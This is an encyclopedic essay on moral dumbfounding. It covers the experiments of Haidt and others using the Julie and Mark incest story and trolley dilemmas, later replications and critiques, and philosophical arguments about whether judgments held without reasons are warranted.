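# Moral dumbfounding: holding a moral judgment after the reasons run out

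## The experiment that named moral dumbfounding, and its repetitions

Moral dumbfounding is keeping a moral judgment while being unable to give a reason for it. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy named it in 2000, after interviews in which students ran out of arguments against certain acts but still condemned them. Psychologists and philosophers have cited it ever since in a dispute about whether people make moral judgments by reasoning or by some faster process.

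The best-known story from the interviews is about Julie and Mark, a college-age brother and sister on holiday together in France. One night they decide to have sex. They use two forms of contraception and enjoy it, but agree not to do it again. They keep the night a secret, which makes them feel closer. This is a harmless-taboo story, in which somebody breaks a taboo but the details rule out the usual harms. Most people who hear it say straight away that the siblings did wrong. Haidt described what usually came next in an interview with the philosopher Tamler Sommers, *Jonathan Haidt* (2005). People brought up genetic defects, and the experimenter pointed to the contraception. They brought up damage to the relationship, though the siblings grow closer in the story. Each time they lost a reason they looked for another. When they ran out, some laughed with puzzlement and embarrassment and said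 they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong.

Haidt, Björklund and Murphy defined moral dumbfounding as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons". In the doctoral thesis *"It's wrong but I can't explain why!" Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, McHugh (2018) separates this definition into four elements: stubbornness, puzzlement, a judgment that the person keeps, and the absence of reasons. McHugh treats only the last two as essential. Anyone who keeps a judgment after another person has pointed out the lack of reasons will look stubborn, and anyone who notices the lack will probably feel puzzled. Many later writers also drop "stubborn" and "puzzled" from the definition. A researcher who requires visible stubbornness and puzzlement will find fewer cases.

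Moral dumbfounding matters to a dispute about what moral judgment is. On the rationalist model, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg did most to establish, moral judgments normally rest on reasons or principles that the person holds. The rival view emphasizes moral intuition, a moral verdict that comes to mind without conscious steps of reasoning. Haidt compares this to seeing that something is beautiful or ugly without deliberating about it. In his 2001 social intuitionist model, such intuitions cause most moral judgments, and reasoning comes later, mainly to persuade others. Haidt offered moral dumbfounding as evidence against the rationalist model, arguing that people who reached a verdict through reasons should be able to state them. People may, however, hold reasons that they fail to voice. The argument also requires that dumbfounding be real and reasonably common, and for a long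 time there was very little evidence on whether it was.

### The 2000 study

Haidt, Koller and Dias ran a forerunner of the study in 1993, comparing moral judgments in Brazil and the United States across ages and social classes. Some of their stories were offensive but harmless: someone cuts up the national flag and cleans the bathroom with it, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, a brother and sister kiss on the mouth. When asked to justify their judgments, some people in both countries gave an unsupported declaration, an answer that repeats the verdict instead of giving a reason, such as "Because it's wrong to eat your dog". This was one of many kinds of answer in the 1993 study, and seven years later Haidt, Björklund and Murphy set out to provoke it.

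Thirty students at the University of Virginia worked through five tasks. The control was Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma, in which a man steals a drug to save his dying wife. It requires balancing two people's interests, and the researchers expected it to encourage analytical reasoning. They compared it with two stories about harmless taboo violations. "Incest" was the story of Julie and Mark. "Cannibal" was about Jennifer, who works in a medical school's pathology lab and takes home a piece of a cadaver, cooks it and eats it.

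The remaining two tasks had no moral content. In Roach, the experimenter asked participants to drink from a glass of juice before and after he dipped a sterilized cockroach in it. In Soul, he offered them two dollars to sign a paper selling him their soul after death, and then to rip the paper up. The paper had a note at the bottom stating that it was not a legal or binding contract.

Every task followed the same steps. The participant gave a verdict or, in Roach and Soul, decided whether to go ahead. The experimenter then played devil's advocate in a filmed interview, arguing against whatever reason the participant gave. Afterwards the participant filled in a questionnaire about how confused, irritated and confident they felt, and how far the judgment rested on reasoning or gut feeling. The researchers used two fixed task orders to balance out order effects, and their planned comparisons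 were between Heinz and each of the other four tasks.

Unsupported declarations were rarest for Heinz and significantly more common for Incest. Admissions of having no reason, in which participants explicitly said they could not give a reason for their judgment, were also rarest for Heinz and were significantly more common for Incest, Cannibal and Soul. The result for Soul suggests that dumbfounding is not limited to moral judgments, because people can also turn down two dollars without being able to say why. Not everyone found the experience uncomfortable. Murphy, the honors student who conducted the interviews, called some participants "comfortably dumbfounded" because they calmly said that they could not explain their verdict.

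Over the course of the interviews, the share of participants who called the siblings' act OK rose from 20% to 32%, a shift of about four people in a group of 30. The 68% who still condemned Julie and Mark at the end may include people whose reasons the experimenter had not refuted, so that figure is not a rate of moral dumbfounding.

The study's most awkward limit is that Haidt, Björklund and Murphy gave no rate of moral dumbfounding. They recorded admissions, declarations, confusion, gut-feeling ratings, "I don't know"s and "dead ends", where a participant gave up on an argument. They called admissions the clearest evidence but never defined what a person had to do to count as dumbfounded. McHugh points out that they compared one type of story with another and did not compare dumbfounded people with the rest.

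The comparison is also flawed. Most participants approved of what Heinz did and condemned Julie, Mark and Jennifer, so they were defending an approval in the reasoning story and a condemnation in the intuition stories. The study can't show whether the type of story or the type of judgment made the difference.

The study had only 30 participants and was not peer reviewed. The report circulated as a manuscript from Virginia, and Lund University issued it in a departmental series as *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000). In a foreword, Haidt called it a description of an interesting phenomenon and gave that as a reason for not submitting it to a journal. His description was fair, but such a study is a weak basis for the role it later played in theories of moral judgment.

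### Repeating it in an interview and on a screen

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) published the first direct repetition in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, and the third chapter of McHugh's thesis gives the full account. They first interviewed 31 students and alumni in Limerick, Ireland. They kept the Heinz, Incest and Cannibal scenarios, dropped the cockroach and soul tasks, and added Trolley, in which a man pushes a large stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five people.

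Two of the old stories needed changes. Pilot participants had objected that eating a body is not research, so in the new Cannibal the donors left their bodies for the general use of the lab. In the new Heinz, the druggist has Heinz arrested. The discussion now focused on the druggist, and most participants blamed him. This change addressed the flaw in the original control, because participants now mostly defended a condemnation in all four stories.

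McHugh and colleagues also defined a measure that counted participants as dumbfounded if they admitted having no reason, or if they made an unsupported declaration and added nothing when questioned further. The follow-up question was essential, because 23 of the 31 participants made an unsupported declaration at some point and then gave reasons for at least one of their judgments.

By this measure, 22 of the 31 participants were dumbfounded at least once: 18 by Incest, 11 by Cannibal, three by Trolley and none by Heinz. The share who called the siblings' act OK rose from 16% to 35% over the interview, similar to the rise in the Virginia study. Dumbfounded participants laughed more often than those who gave reasons (2.8 times a minute against 1.2), smiled for more of the time (32% against 16%) and were silent for longer. Laughter and smiling were about equally common whether a person admitted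 having no reason or fell back on a declaration, which gives some support for counting both as dumbfounding. However, McHugh alone coded the recordings, and the sample was about as small as the Virginia study's 30.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, had argued that participants give way to the interviewer's objections to avoid seeming uncooperative, so McHugh and colleagues moved the task to a computer. Seventy-two students read the four stories, judged them, and clicked through the same counterarguments. They were then asked how the act could be wrong when it had harmed nobody, or were given a similar challenge suited to the story. They could choose "There is nothing wrong", a ready-made declaration such as "Incest is just wrong", or "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason".

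Sixty-eight of the 72 chose the declaration at least once. McHugh rightly does not believe that figure. People in interviews mostly made such declarations as a last resort, but here, offering one in a list made it look like an acceptable answer, and choosing it was the quickest way to the next page.

The revised task replaced the declaration with "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". A new group of 72 students took it in a college computer lab, and 101 people recruited through Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, took it online. Averaged over the four stories, the students admitted having no reason in 20% of their answers, and the online participants did so in 16%. Some participants claimed to have a valid reason but then typed only "They are related" or another restatement of the verdict. Including these answers raises the rates to 32% and 24%.

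| Study | What counted as moral dumbfounding | Average over four stories | Julie and Mark | People dumbfounded at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, 31 people | Admission only | 17% | 32% | 16 (52%) |
| Interview, 31 people | Admission, or declaration with nothing to follow | 26% | 58% | 22 (71%) |
| First computer task, 72 students | Choosing a ready-made declaration | 66% | 75% | 68 (94%) |
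| Revised task, 72 students | Choosing an admission | 20% | 25% | 40 (56%) |
| Revised task, 72 students | Admission, or typed restatement of the verdict | 32% | 43% | 57 (79%) |
| Revised task, 101 online | Choosing an admission | 16% | 16% | 44 (44%) |
| Revised task, 101 online | Admission, or typed restatement of the verdict | 24% | 28% | 57 (56%) |

Estimates of how common moral dumbfounding is thus range from 16% to 94% within one research program, and they depend as much on the denominator as on the measure. In the interview, 11 people ended by saying that Julie and Mark did nothing wrong. Of the 20 who still condemned them, 18 (90%) were dumbfounded. The same calculation on the wider measure gives 52% for the students at their computers and 40% for the online sample. Nearly a third of the online participants saw nothing wrong with the siblings' act in the first place, which accounts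 for much of that sample's low rate on the story.

Admissions of having no reason, counted alone, vary less than the other figures in the table. They make up 17% of responses face to face, 20% in the computer lab and 16% online, even though the interview seems to have pressed people harder. (On a seven-point scale of how much they had changed their minds, interviewees averaged 2.9, the lab students 2.0 and the online participants 1.7.) These similar rates would be hard to explain if social pressure were the only cause of the admissions.

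Dumbfounding varied less across stories on the computer than in the interview. Nobody was dumbfounded by the Heinz story in the interview, but on the computer 18% of the students and 12% of the online sample said they could not think of a reason. In neither group did the rate of such admissions differ significantly between stories. Reasons for condemning a druggist who has a desperate husband arrested are easy to find, so some of these people must not have cared to look for one. The same is probably true of some who gave that answer about the Incest story. McHugh suggests that the computer task captures a rough first impression of how hard a judgment is to defend, which discussion then sharpens.

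*Moral Dumbfounding*, a lecture from a 2025–26 university course on moral psychology, is blunter and doubts that the online versions worked at all. It also treats the comparison with Heinz as the important part of the design, because hypotheses about relative levels of dumbfounding are easier to test than hypotheses about absolute levels. On that view, only the interview clearly reproduced the result of 2000. When the two revised samples are pooled and typed restatements are counted, Incest and Cannibal produce more dumbfounded answers than Heinz and Trolley (110 against 79), but the gap is far smaller than in the interview (29 against 3).

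All of these participants were Western or, in the online sample, probably mostly American. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. They found dumbfounded responses there too, but the story that produced the highest rate differed. It was Cannibal in the Chinese sample and Trolley in the other two. In Trolley, dumbfounded participants judged it wrong to push the man, heard the argument that five lives outweigh one, and could neither answer it nor give a reason of their own. Incest, the story that made the phenomenon famous, produces the highest rate mainly in Western samples.

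Unlike the harmless-taboo stories, the Trolley story includes a man's death, which is the most obvious reason to condemn the act. The Trolley result therefore suggests that people can be dumbfounded when someone has outargued their reason, as well as when the story has removed it.

### Giving people less room to think

In 2008, Haidt and Björklund wrote that they had repeated the basic design of the 2000 study with half the participants under cognitive load, a side task that takes up part of a person's working memory. They reported that load increased moral dumbfounding but did not change people's judgments or how easily they were persuaded. Their theory predicts this result, because if intuition produces the judgment and slower thought supplies the reasons, interfering with slower thought should make reasons harder to find without changing the judgment. They described the study in one sentence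 and, as McHugh notes, never reported it in full.

McHugh ran four load studies of his own. In the first, 66 students answered questions about Julie and Mark, and half of them had to remember a string of eight letters and digits while they did so. As predicted, fewer students under load said they could give a valid reason, 12 of 33 compared with 21 of 33 in the control group. But load did not increase dumbfounding. Six students under load admitted having no reason, compared with seven in the control group, while 15 under load said there was nothing wrong, compared with five. Load seemed to make people drop their verdict, whereas Haidt and Björklund had reported that people kept it.

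The result is still shaky. The sample was only large enough to detect a large effect. Also, 13 people under load declined to condemn the siblings at the first question, compared with seven in the control group, so part of the gap existed before anyone argued with them.

The result did not reappear in the second study, in which 100 online participants had to remember patterns of dots, simple ones in the control group and complex ones under load. Sixteen of 51 were dumbfounded under load and 11 of 49 in the control group, while the numbers who gave reasons were almost equal, at 24 and 25. The difference in dumbfounding is in the direction that Haidt and Björklund reported, but it could easily be due to chance, and a study of this size would miss a modest effect more often than not. Two more online versions followed, along with three studies that tried to make reasons easier to find. McHugh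 judges the evidence from all seven to be weak. A small effect of load on moral dumbfounding remains possible, but the claim of a clear one still depends on a study whose numbers nobody outside the original team can check.

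## Do dumbfounded people lack reasons, or fail to voice them?

Interviews and questionnaires record what people say about their judgments, and there are three rival explanations of why some people end up giving no reasons. Haidt thinks reasons did not produce the judgment. The philosopher Daniel Jacobson and the psychologist Edward Royzman reply that people have good reasons, which the interviewer pushes them to drop. Researchers who compare morality to grammar think people follow principles they cannot consciously access.

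### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

*The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes the social intuitionist model as six links, four of them central. Someone hears about an act and judges it by moral intuition. If asked why, they look for arguments to support the judgment they have already made. Those arguments can change other people's minds, mainly by triggering new intuitions in them. Simply learning that a friend has condemned the act can also change their minds.

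The other two links let people change their own minds by thinking. People can override an intuition with logic, which Haidt expects to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and they have attention to spare. They can also put themselves in someone else's place and feel a new intuition that competes with the first. Haidt expects both to be uncommon, except perhaps among philosophers.

Hindriks (2015) takes the main message of the dumbfounding research to be that reason is powerless in moral matters. Haidt's stated claim is narrower: reasoning is rarely the direct cause of a moral judgment. He also calls his model a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of his evidence comes from outside morality. In one experiment he cites, people took electric shocks after swallowing a dummy pill that supposedly caused the same symptoms as a shock. They tolerated four times as much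 shock as people without the pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their pounding hearts. Only a quarter of the pill group said they had made that connection. The rest gave other explanations for their tolerance, such as having built radios as a teenager.

Dumbfounding gives Haidt an example from moral judgment itself, and it bears on whether beliefs about harm cause moral judgments or result from them. In 1991 the psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues found that people who condemned abortion, pornography or incest also talked about harmful consequences, while people who saw nothing wrong generally mentioned none. That pattern fits either explanation, and harmless-taboo stories offer a way to tell them apart. If people still condemn an act after the story removes the harm, their judgment did not depend on the harm. But this inference only works if they accept that the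 harm is gone.

### Reasons that people hold but do not voice

Jacobson thought participants had good grounds not to accept that the acts were harmless. In *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Stupefaction* (2012), he called the contraception in the Julie and Mark story a red herring. In a passage that Royzman and colleagues quote, he says the real danger is that the siblings "will do irreparable harm to their relationship as siblings". He considered their act reckless even if no harm resulted. Of the Cannibal story, he argued that if people learned what Jennifer had done, fewer of them would leave their bodies to the lab. On Jacobson's account, participants who fall silent still have reasons but have given up arguing with an experimenter in a position of authority.

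Royzman and colleagues tested this idea on undergraduates in three studies. The first, a credulity check, tested whether people believe the story's claim that no harm follows. Twenty-four students rated how believable they found parts of the story, from 0 to 100. They readily believed that Julie and Mark would keep their secret (83 on average), but doubted that the two would never have sex again (37). They hardly believed that the relationship would be unharmed (24.75) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings and those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of the four claims below 40. Nobody had asked these students whether the act was wrong, although some had surely formed a view as they read.

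An interviewer might talk people out of such doubts, so the second study repeated the devil's-advocate interview with 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the act. They chose their reasons from a list, which separated harm that will happen from harm that could have happened, and they could add their own. The interviewer then told them "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur" and asked for their reasons again. None of the 19 who heard this argument reversed their verdict, but the average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. Fifteen of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. These are the usual signs of dumbfounding, yet in the credulity check that followed, all 21 said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences.

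When the researchers pointed out this contradiction to 17 of them, all 17 agreed they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody would be harmed.

This is good evidence that an interview can make people with reasons look as if they have none. It is weaker evidence that this happened in the 2000 study, which did not report the exact wording of its counterarguments. Royzman's interviewer told participants to keep the absence of harm in mind and offered them a ready-made admission, and ready-made answers can inflate the number of people who seem dumbfounded.

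The third study was an attempt to count the people who really had no reason. Fifty-three students judged the story, and 36 said that what Julie and Mark did was not OK. Four weeks later they took a credulity check and said whether breaking an established norm for fun is wrong only if somebody gets hurt or wrong in itself. Students who expected harm had a harm-based reason to condemn the siblings, and those who thought breaking a norm was wrong in itself had a norm-based one. Removing everyone with either kind of reason left 14 of the 53.

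Ten of these 14 had said that the act was OK, so only four had condemned it without a reason. The researchers interviewed all four about the inconsistency. One man said that he had only been reporting the prevailing norm and did not condemn the act himself. One woman changed her verdict, and another gave up the principle that breaking a norm is wrong only if it hurts someone. The last man kept both his verdict and the principle, and he was the only one of the 53 people (1.9%) whom the study counted as dumbfounded.

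That rate depends on the denominator. The same man is 3% of the 36 students who condemned the siblings and 7% of the 14 who had no reason to. The rate also depends on whether it is measured before or after the interviews. Before them, four people were dumbfounded, which is 8% of the sample and 29% of the 14. McHugh, McGann and colleagues object in *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020) that pointing out an inconsistency puts people under pressure to appear consistent. Royzman's team attributes dumbfounding to social pressure, so it should also consider whether pressure in the interviews caused some of the drop from four to one.

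The exclusions matter even more. Thirty-six of the 53 students could not believe there would be no bad consequences, so the questions about harm must have cut the sample to 17 or fewer, and the norm question can have removed at most three more. The low estimate therefore depends almost entirely on counting an expectation of harm as a reason for the judgment. The results give some support for doing so, because they show the kind of gap the rationalist model predicts. Of the 39 students with a reason, 32 (82%) condemned the siblings, compared with four of the 14 (29%) without one.

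The norm question matters more for interpreting unsupported declarations. Students who had justified their verdict with something like "Incest is fundamentally wrong" were more likely to say, four weeks later, that breaking a norm is wrong in itself. Royzman and colleagues conclude that such declarations can be shorthand for a principle. McHugh and colleagues answer that restating an intuition is different from giving a reason for it. If saying that incest is wrong counted as a reason, almost nobody could be dumbfounded by the sibling story, because anyone who condemns incest can say that. A general view about norms is a better candidate for a reason, because it does not just repeat the verdict.

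People may also have a harm-based reason without doubting anything in the story. They condemn a drunk driver for the risk, even if the driver gets home without hurting anyone. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, applied this idea to harmless taboos. In two online samples, people who saw a greater risk that an act would cause harm tended to judge it more wrong. The correlations were 0.64 and 0.61 for a version of Julie and Mark in which they are first cousins, and 0.42 and 0.57 for Jennifer.

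A further experiment with 636 people tested whether thoughts of harm affect the judgment. Some read about three ways the act could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing. Others read about three irrelevant differences, such as a trip to Switzerland instead of France. Reading about possible harms raised the average wrongness rating from 4.57 to 5.04 on a seven-point scale for the cousins, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for Jennifer.

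These small effects show that thinking about harm can make a judgment harsher, but they don't show what produced the judgment. Disgust also predicted condemnation better than perceived risk did in five of the six stories that Stanley and colleagues compared, and its correlation with condemnation was 0.80 in the story about the cousins. By contrast, Royzman and colleagues had found that doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted condemnation, and that disgust did not reliably improve the prediction once the analysis included those doubts. However, they measured disgust only as nausea, gagging and loss of appetite, and did so six weeks after the students had made their judgments.

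### Which comes first, the harm or the wrong?

Expecting harm may lead people to condemn the siblings, or it may result from condemning them. In *The myth of harmless wrongs in moral cognition* (2014), Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward reported that people perceive harm even in acts with no obvious victim, such as having sex with a corpse or covering a Bible with feces. This could mean that people condemn such acts because they perceive harm. But Royzman and colleagues accept that people may instead infer harm from wrongness, much as they might infer from feeling tired that they overworked the day before.

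They reply that it does not matter whether the judgment or the expectation of harm came first. Someone who sincerely expects harm has a reason to condemn the act, and so does not meet the definition of moral dumbfounding. They are right about the definition, but Haidt used dumbfounding as evidence about what causes moral judgments. If a judgment produced the expectation of harm, the expectation can't have caused the judgment. The social intuitionist model could therefore be correct even if nobody were ever dumbfounded in the strict sense.

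McHugh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a story about two friends. Pat doesn't want to go swimming because it is too much effort. John adds that the place will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" Pat endorses this reason but had already decided without it. They argue that to show a judgment rests on a reason, researchers need to check whether people state the reason without prompting and apply it consistently.

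They ran three online studies using the Julie and Mark story. Participants judged the siblings and wrote down a reason before seeing any counterarguments. After the counterarguments, they chose among the same three answers as in the revised computer task of 2017. They also answered Royzman's questions about harm and norms. In the second and third studies, participants said whether it is wrong for two people to do something that could harm either of them, and whether boxing and contact sports such as rugby are wrong. The table shows how many of the participants remaining after each exclusion admitted having no reason.

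| Who was left out | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 (18%) | 21 of 111 (19%) | 88 of 502 (18%) |
| Anyone who endorsed a harm-based or norm-based reason | 0 of 14 (0%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 84 (11%) |
| Only people who endorsed such a reason and had also stated it unprompted | 8 of 52 (15%) | 9 of 61 (15%) | 52 of 294 (18%) |
| The same, but harm-based reasons counted only if applied consistently | Not tested | 10 of 73 (14%) | 69 of 345 (20%) |

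Nine people in the largest study counted as dumbfounded even under Royzman's rule (second row), but nobody interviewed them afterwards to see whether they would change their answers.

The best argument against that rule comes from the people who saw nothing wrong. In the largest study, 66 of these 125 people endorsed a harm-based or norm-based reason for condemning the siblings but still did not condemn them, so endorsing a reason is poor evidence that it drives a person's judgment. McHugh and colleagues also point out that their own rules wrongly exclude only six or seven of the 125. But that improvement was almost guaranteed, because people who think an act is fine rarely write down reasons why it is wrong.

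A more serious problem with their first test is that it counts only stated reasons, so if some people have reasons they can't put into words, it will wrongly treat them as having none. This means the test can't address the suggestion by Stanley and colleagues that reasons about risk are hard to articulate. It does help answer Jacobson's claim that participants give in to the experimenter, because they wrote their reasons before anyone had argued with them.

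The consistency test is too demanding. Only one of the 111 people in the second study applied the harm principle to all three questions, but hardly anybody believes that every risky activity is wrong. Someone can accept boxing and still object to risking a family relationship for fun. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles of this kind.

The lecturer in *Moral Dumbfounding* has a different objection to Royzman's studies. Royzman's team used only the Julie and Mark story, so it never tested whether harmless taboos produce more dumbfounding than a story that involves harm, such as Heinz. The lecturer considers that comparison essential.

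The objection is sound, but adding the Heinz story would not be enough. An interviewer can answer many objections to Julie and Mark by saying that nobody was harmed, but has no similar reply for Heinz. People might therefore withdraw more of their reasons for condemning the siblings, even if they held as many reasons in both cases. A fair test would need a comparison story and a credulity check, and none of these studies has both.

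### Principles that people follow but cannot state

English speakers say "an old wooden chair" and reject "a wooden old chair", but few can state the rule they are following. The philosopher Susan Dwyer, the psychologist Marc Hauser and the legal scholar John Mikhail have argued that moral judgment works in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* calls this linguistic analogy perhaps the most influential research program to combine innate and cultural factors in moral judgment. In 2009 Dwyer applied it to moral dumbfounding, as an alternative to theories that trace moral judgments to emotion. If the analogy holds, people who can't justify a moral judgment may still be following a principle, as speakers do when they can't explain why a sentence sounds wrong.

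In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) looked for such a principle by giving trolley problems to about 5,000 participants on a website. In one case, Denise can turn a runaway train onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, and 89% said this was permissible. In another, Frank can save five people by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the train's path, and only 11% said this was permissible.

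These cases differ in several ways; for example, Frank touches his victim and Denise does not. The researchers therefore wrote another pair that differed in only one respect. Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train onto a side track, where hitting a heavy object will slow it enough for five men to escape. The object is a man in Ned's case, while in Oscar's a man is standing in front of it. Ned needs the train to hit the man, whereas for Oscar the man's death is a side effect. Of those who judged each case, 56% said that Ned may throw the switch and 72% said that Oscar may. This fits the principle of double effect, which permits some harms as foreseen side effects of doing good but not as the means to it. The difference appeared in every demographic group large enough to test.

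Most people could not explain why they had judged the cases differently. Hauser and colleagues accepted any explanation that named a factual difference between the two cases and based the judgment on it. Even so, 70% of the 330 people whose explanations they analyzed for Denise and Frank failed to give one. Some said it was a gut feeling. Others defended one verdict by counting lives and the other by saying that killing is wrong, without reconciling the two. People who had read moral philosophy did better, but 59% of them still failed. For Ned and Oscar, 20 of 23 people failed.

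These failures resemble dumbfounding, but an aversion to physically attacking someone can't explain why people judge Ned and Oscar differently, since both throw a switch. Some part of the mind must be sensitive to whether a death is a means or a side effect, even when the person can't report that distinction. Hauser and colleagues noted that even if participants had picked the right principle from a list, their choice could have been a rationalization after the fact. McHugh's team later raised the same problem with Royzman's questions.

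The share of people who clearly failed to explain their verdicts falls from 70% to 39% for Denise and Frank, and from 87% to 29% for Ned and Oscar, if the excluded answers are counted. The researchers left out 267 of the 597 people asked to explain their verdicts on the first pair, and 45 of the 68 asked about the second. These people had written nothing or had added assumptions, such as that a man's body can't stop a train. But that assumption is a sensible reason for a verdict, much like doubting that Julie and Mark's relationship would survive.

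It is also unclear how far this explanation extends to Julie and Mark. The trolley cases have a candidate principle and a pair of stories that isolates it. The study offers no principle that people might apply to incest without being able to state it, and everybody can state the obvious candidate, that incest is wrong.

The philosopher Andrew Sneddon argued in 2007 that Haidt and Hauser are both wrong to look for the explanation inside the individual. He proposed that dumbfounding arises from the way people reason together. In his view, the community holds the reasons, and individuals can rely on them without knowing them, much as patients rely on doctors to know why a medicine works. People interviewed alone can't consult others who could supply the missing argument. If Sneddon is right, a person's judgment can be well supported even if that person lacks a reason for it. The experiments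 so far have questioned people one at a time, so they can't distinguish his explanation from Haidt's. Letting dumbfounded participants consult people who share their verdict would start to test the difference.

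## What an unexplained moral judgment is worth as evidence

Moral dumbfounding shows that some people can't give a reason for a moral judgment. A critic who moves from this psychological finding to the ethical claim that their judgment is unwarranted must also assume that a moral judgment is warranted only if the person who holds it can state a reason for it.

This premise is too strong. People can recognize a friend's face, or hear that "a wooden old chair" sounds wrong, without being able to explain how, and this gives them no reason to doubt themselves. Those judgments are easy to check, though, because the friend answers to her name and other speakers agree about the chair. Moral judgments are harder to check, so the critic can adopt the weaker premise that an unexplained judgment deserves trust only if the process behind it tends to give correct judgments of that kind. Much of the philosophical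 debate about Julie and Mark concerns whether people's reaction to them meets that condition.

### Singer's debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses support once we see what caused it. In the usual evolutionary version, the first premise is that natural selection explains why people hold some moral belief. The second is that selection favors beliefs that help people survive and have children, whether or not those beliefs are true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* calls this an "off-track process". The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified.

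The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case of this kind in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). He uses Julie and Mark only to show that intuition produces the verdict, and applies the evolutionary explanation to trolley problems. Our ancestors lived in small groups and could kill only up close, by hitting, strangling or clubbing. Singer thinks this is why pushing a man off a bridge horrifies people but throwing a switch that kills someone does not. He cites brain scans by the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which close-up cases produced more activity in areas associated with emotion. People who approved of pushing the man also took longer to answer, as though they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer concludes that the two cases probably don't differ morally, because whether a way of killing existed a million years ago has no moral importance. His explanation does not cover Ned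 and Oscar, since both throw a switch.

Singer later applied the argument to incest. In 2012, he and the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued that the belief that incest is wrong is unjustified. They trace it to an aversion that evolved regardless of whether incest is wrong, as Jaquet (2018) reports in *Evolution and utilitarianism*. In 2012, a European court upheld a German man's conviction for having sex with his sister. Singer (2014) asked in *Should Adult Sibling Incest Be a Crime* whether repugnance at incest should decide what is a crime. That repugnance may have helped ancestors who had no effective contraception, but Julie and Mark used two kinds of contraception.

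The evolutionary history of the incest taboo is disputed. In 1891 the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together come to feel sexual aversion to each other, and that the taboo grew out of this aversion. Cofnas (2020), in *Are moral norms rooted in instincts*, argues that the theory doesn't explain why an aversion to people one grew up with would lead to a taboo about siblings. Nor does it explain why the taboo applies to everyone, since people who dislike doing something don't usually want to forbid it to others. Cofnas finds it more plausible that people noticed that inbreeding produced unhealthy children and made a rule against it. He cites a survey of 60 cultures in which 20 had some version of that explanation. Wilson, in *Incest, Incest Avoidance, and Attachment*, defends a form of Westermarck's theory.

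If Cofnas is right, the incest taboo began for a good reason, the danger to children, but Julie and Mark will not have children. A critic can therefore argue, without appealing to evolution, that people's verdict stays the same even when the fact that once justified it is missing. This argument is better than Singer's because it does not depend on a disputed history. It still assumes that danger to children was the only thing wrong with incest, which people who condemn Julie and Mark deny.

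Debunking may also discredit too much. The philosopher Guy Kahane points out that people probably believe pain is bad because avoiding pain helped their ancestors survive. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, it discredits this one too, along with much of the case for caring about harm. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that pain motivates people by itself, so believing that it is bad brought no extra advantage, while believing that incest is wrong restrains people who feel tempted. Jaquet objects that most people already find incest disgusting, so that belief would add little too. He proposes instead that what is good or bad for a person depends on that person's attitudes, whereas moral truths do not. Pain would then be bad for us because we dislike it, however the dislike arose. This saves Singer's position only if we accept that the two kinds of value differ in this way.

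### Self-evidence, repugnance and trained feeling

Ethical intuitionists hold that some moral truths need no further reason. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that a mature person who thinks carefully about promises can see that there is a duty to keep them, much as one can see that a mathematical axiom is true. Robert Audi, a more recent intuitionist, calls a claim self-evident if understanding it adequately is enough to justify believing it. Such a claim need not be obvious, and may take a lot of reflection to grasp. On this view, someone who says "It's just wrong" may be justified in giving no further reason.

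The story's stipulation that nobody was harmed does not undermine this defence, because a self-evident duty need not rest on harm. But Ross claimed self-evidence only for general principles, such as keeping promises, repaying favors and not injuring others. He denied it for verdicts on particular acts, where several duties can conflict. None of the duties on his list is about incest, and the duty not to injure others does not support condemning the siblings if they injured nobody. An intuitionist who condemns them needs another principle, perhaps that incest is wrong even when it is harmless.

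Many people who understand that principle reject it. Audi can allow for this, since he thinks a person can understand a self-evident claim without believing it. But Crisp (2025), who also relies on rational intuition, argues in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that philosophers should suspend judgment when people as competent as they are disagree with them. A sizeable minority of participants saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. Anyone who accepts Crisp's rule and still judges it wrong would need a reason to think those participants less competent.

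In a 1997 essay against human cloning, the bioethicist Leon Kass defended feelings of disgust, calling repugnance, in crucial cases, "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power completely to articulate it". His examples included incest between father and daughter, even with consent, and eating human flesh. He doubted that anyone could give an argument that matched the horror of such acts, but denied that this made the horror suspect. On his view, then, being dumbfounded does not discredit a person's moral judgment.

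The stipulation doesn't refute Kass's view either, since he thinks repugnance can reveal a violation that no list of harms captures. But he conceded that people now calmly accept some things that once revolted them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that disgust has also fed racism and hostility to gay people. So Kass needs a way to identify the crucial cases in which repugnance is wise. He can't rely on the strength of the feeling, because people felt just as strongly when they were wrong. Any other test would have to appeal to reasons, which a dumbfounded person lacks.

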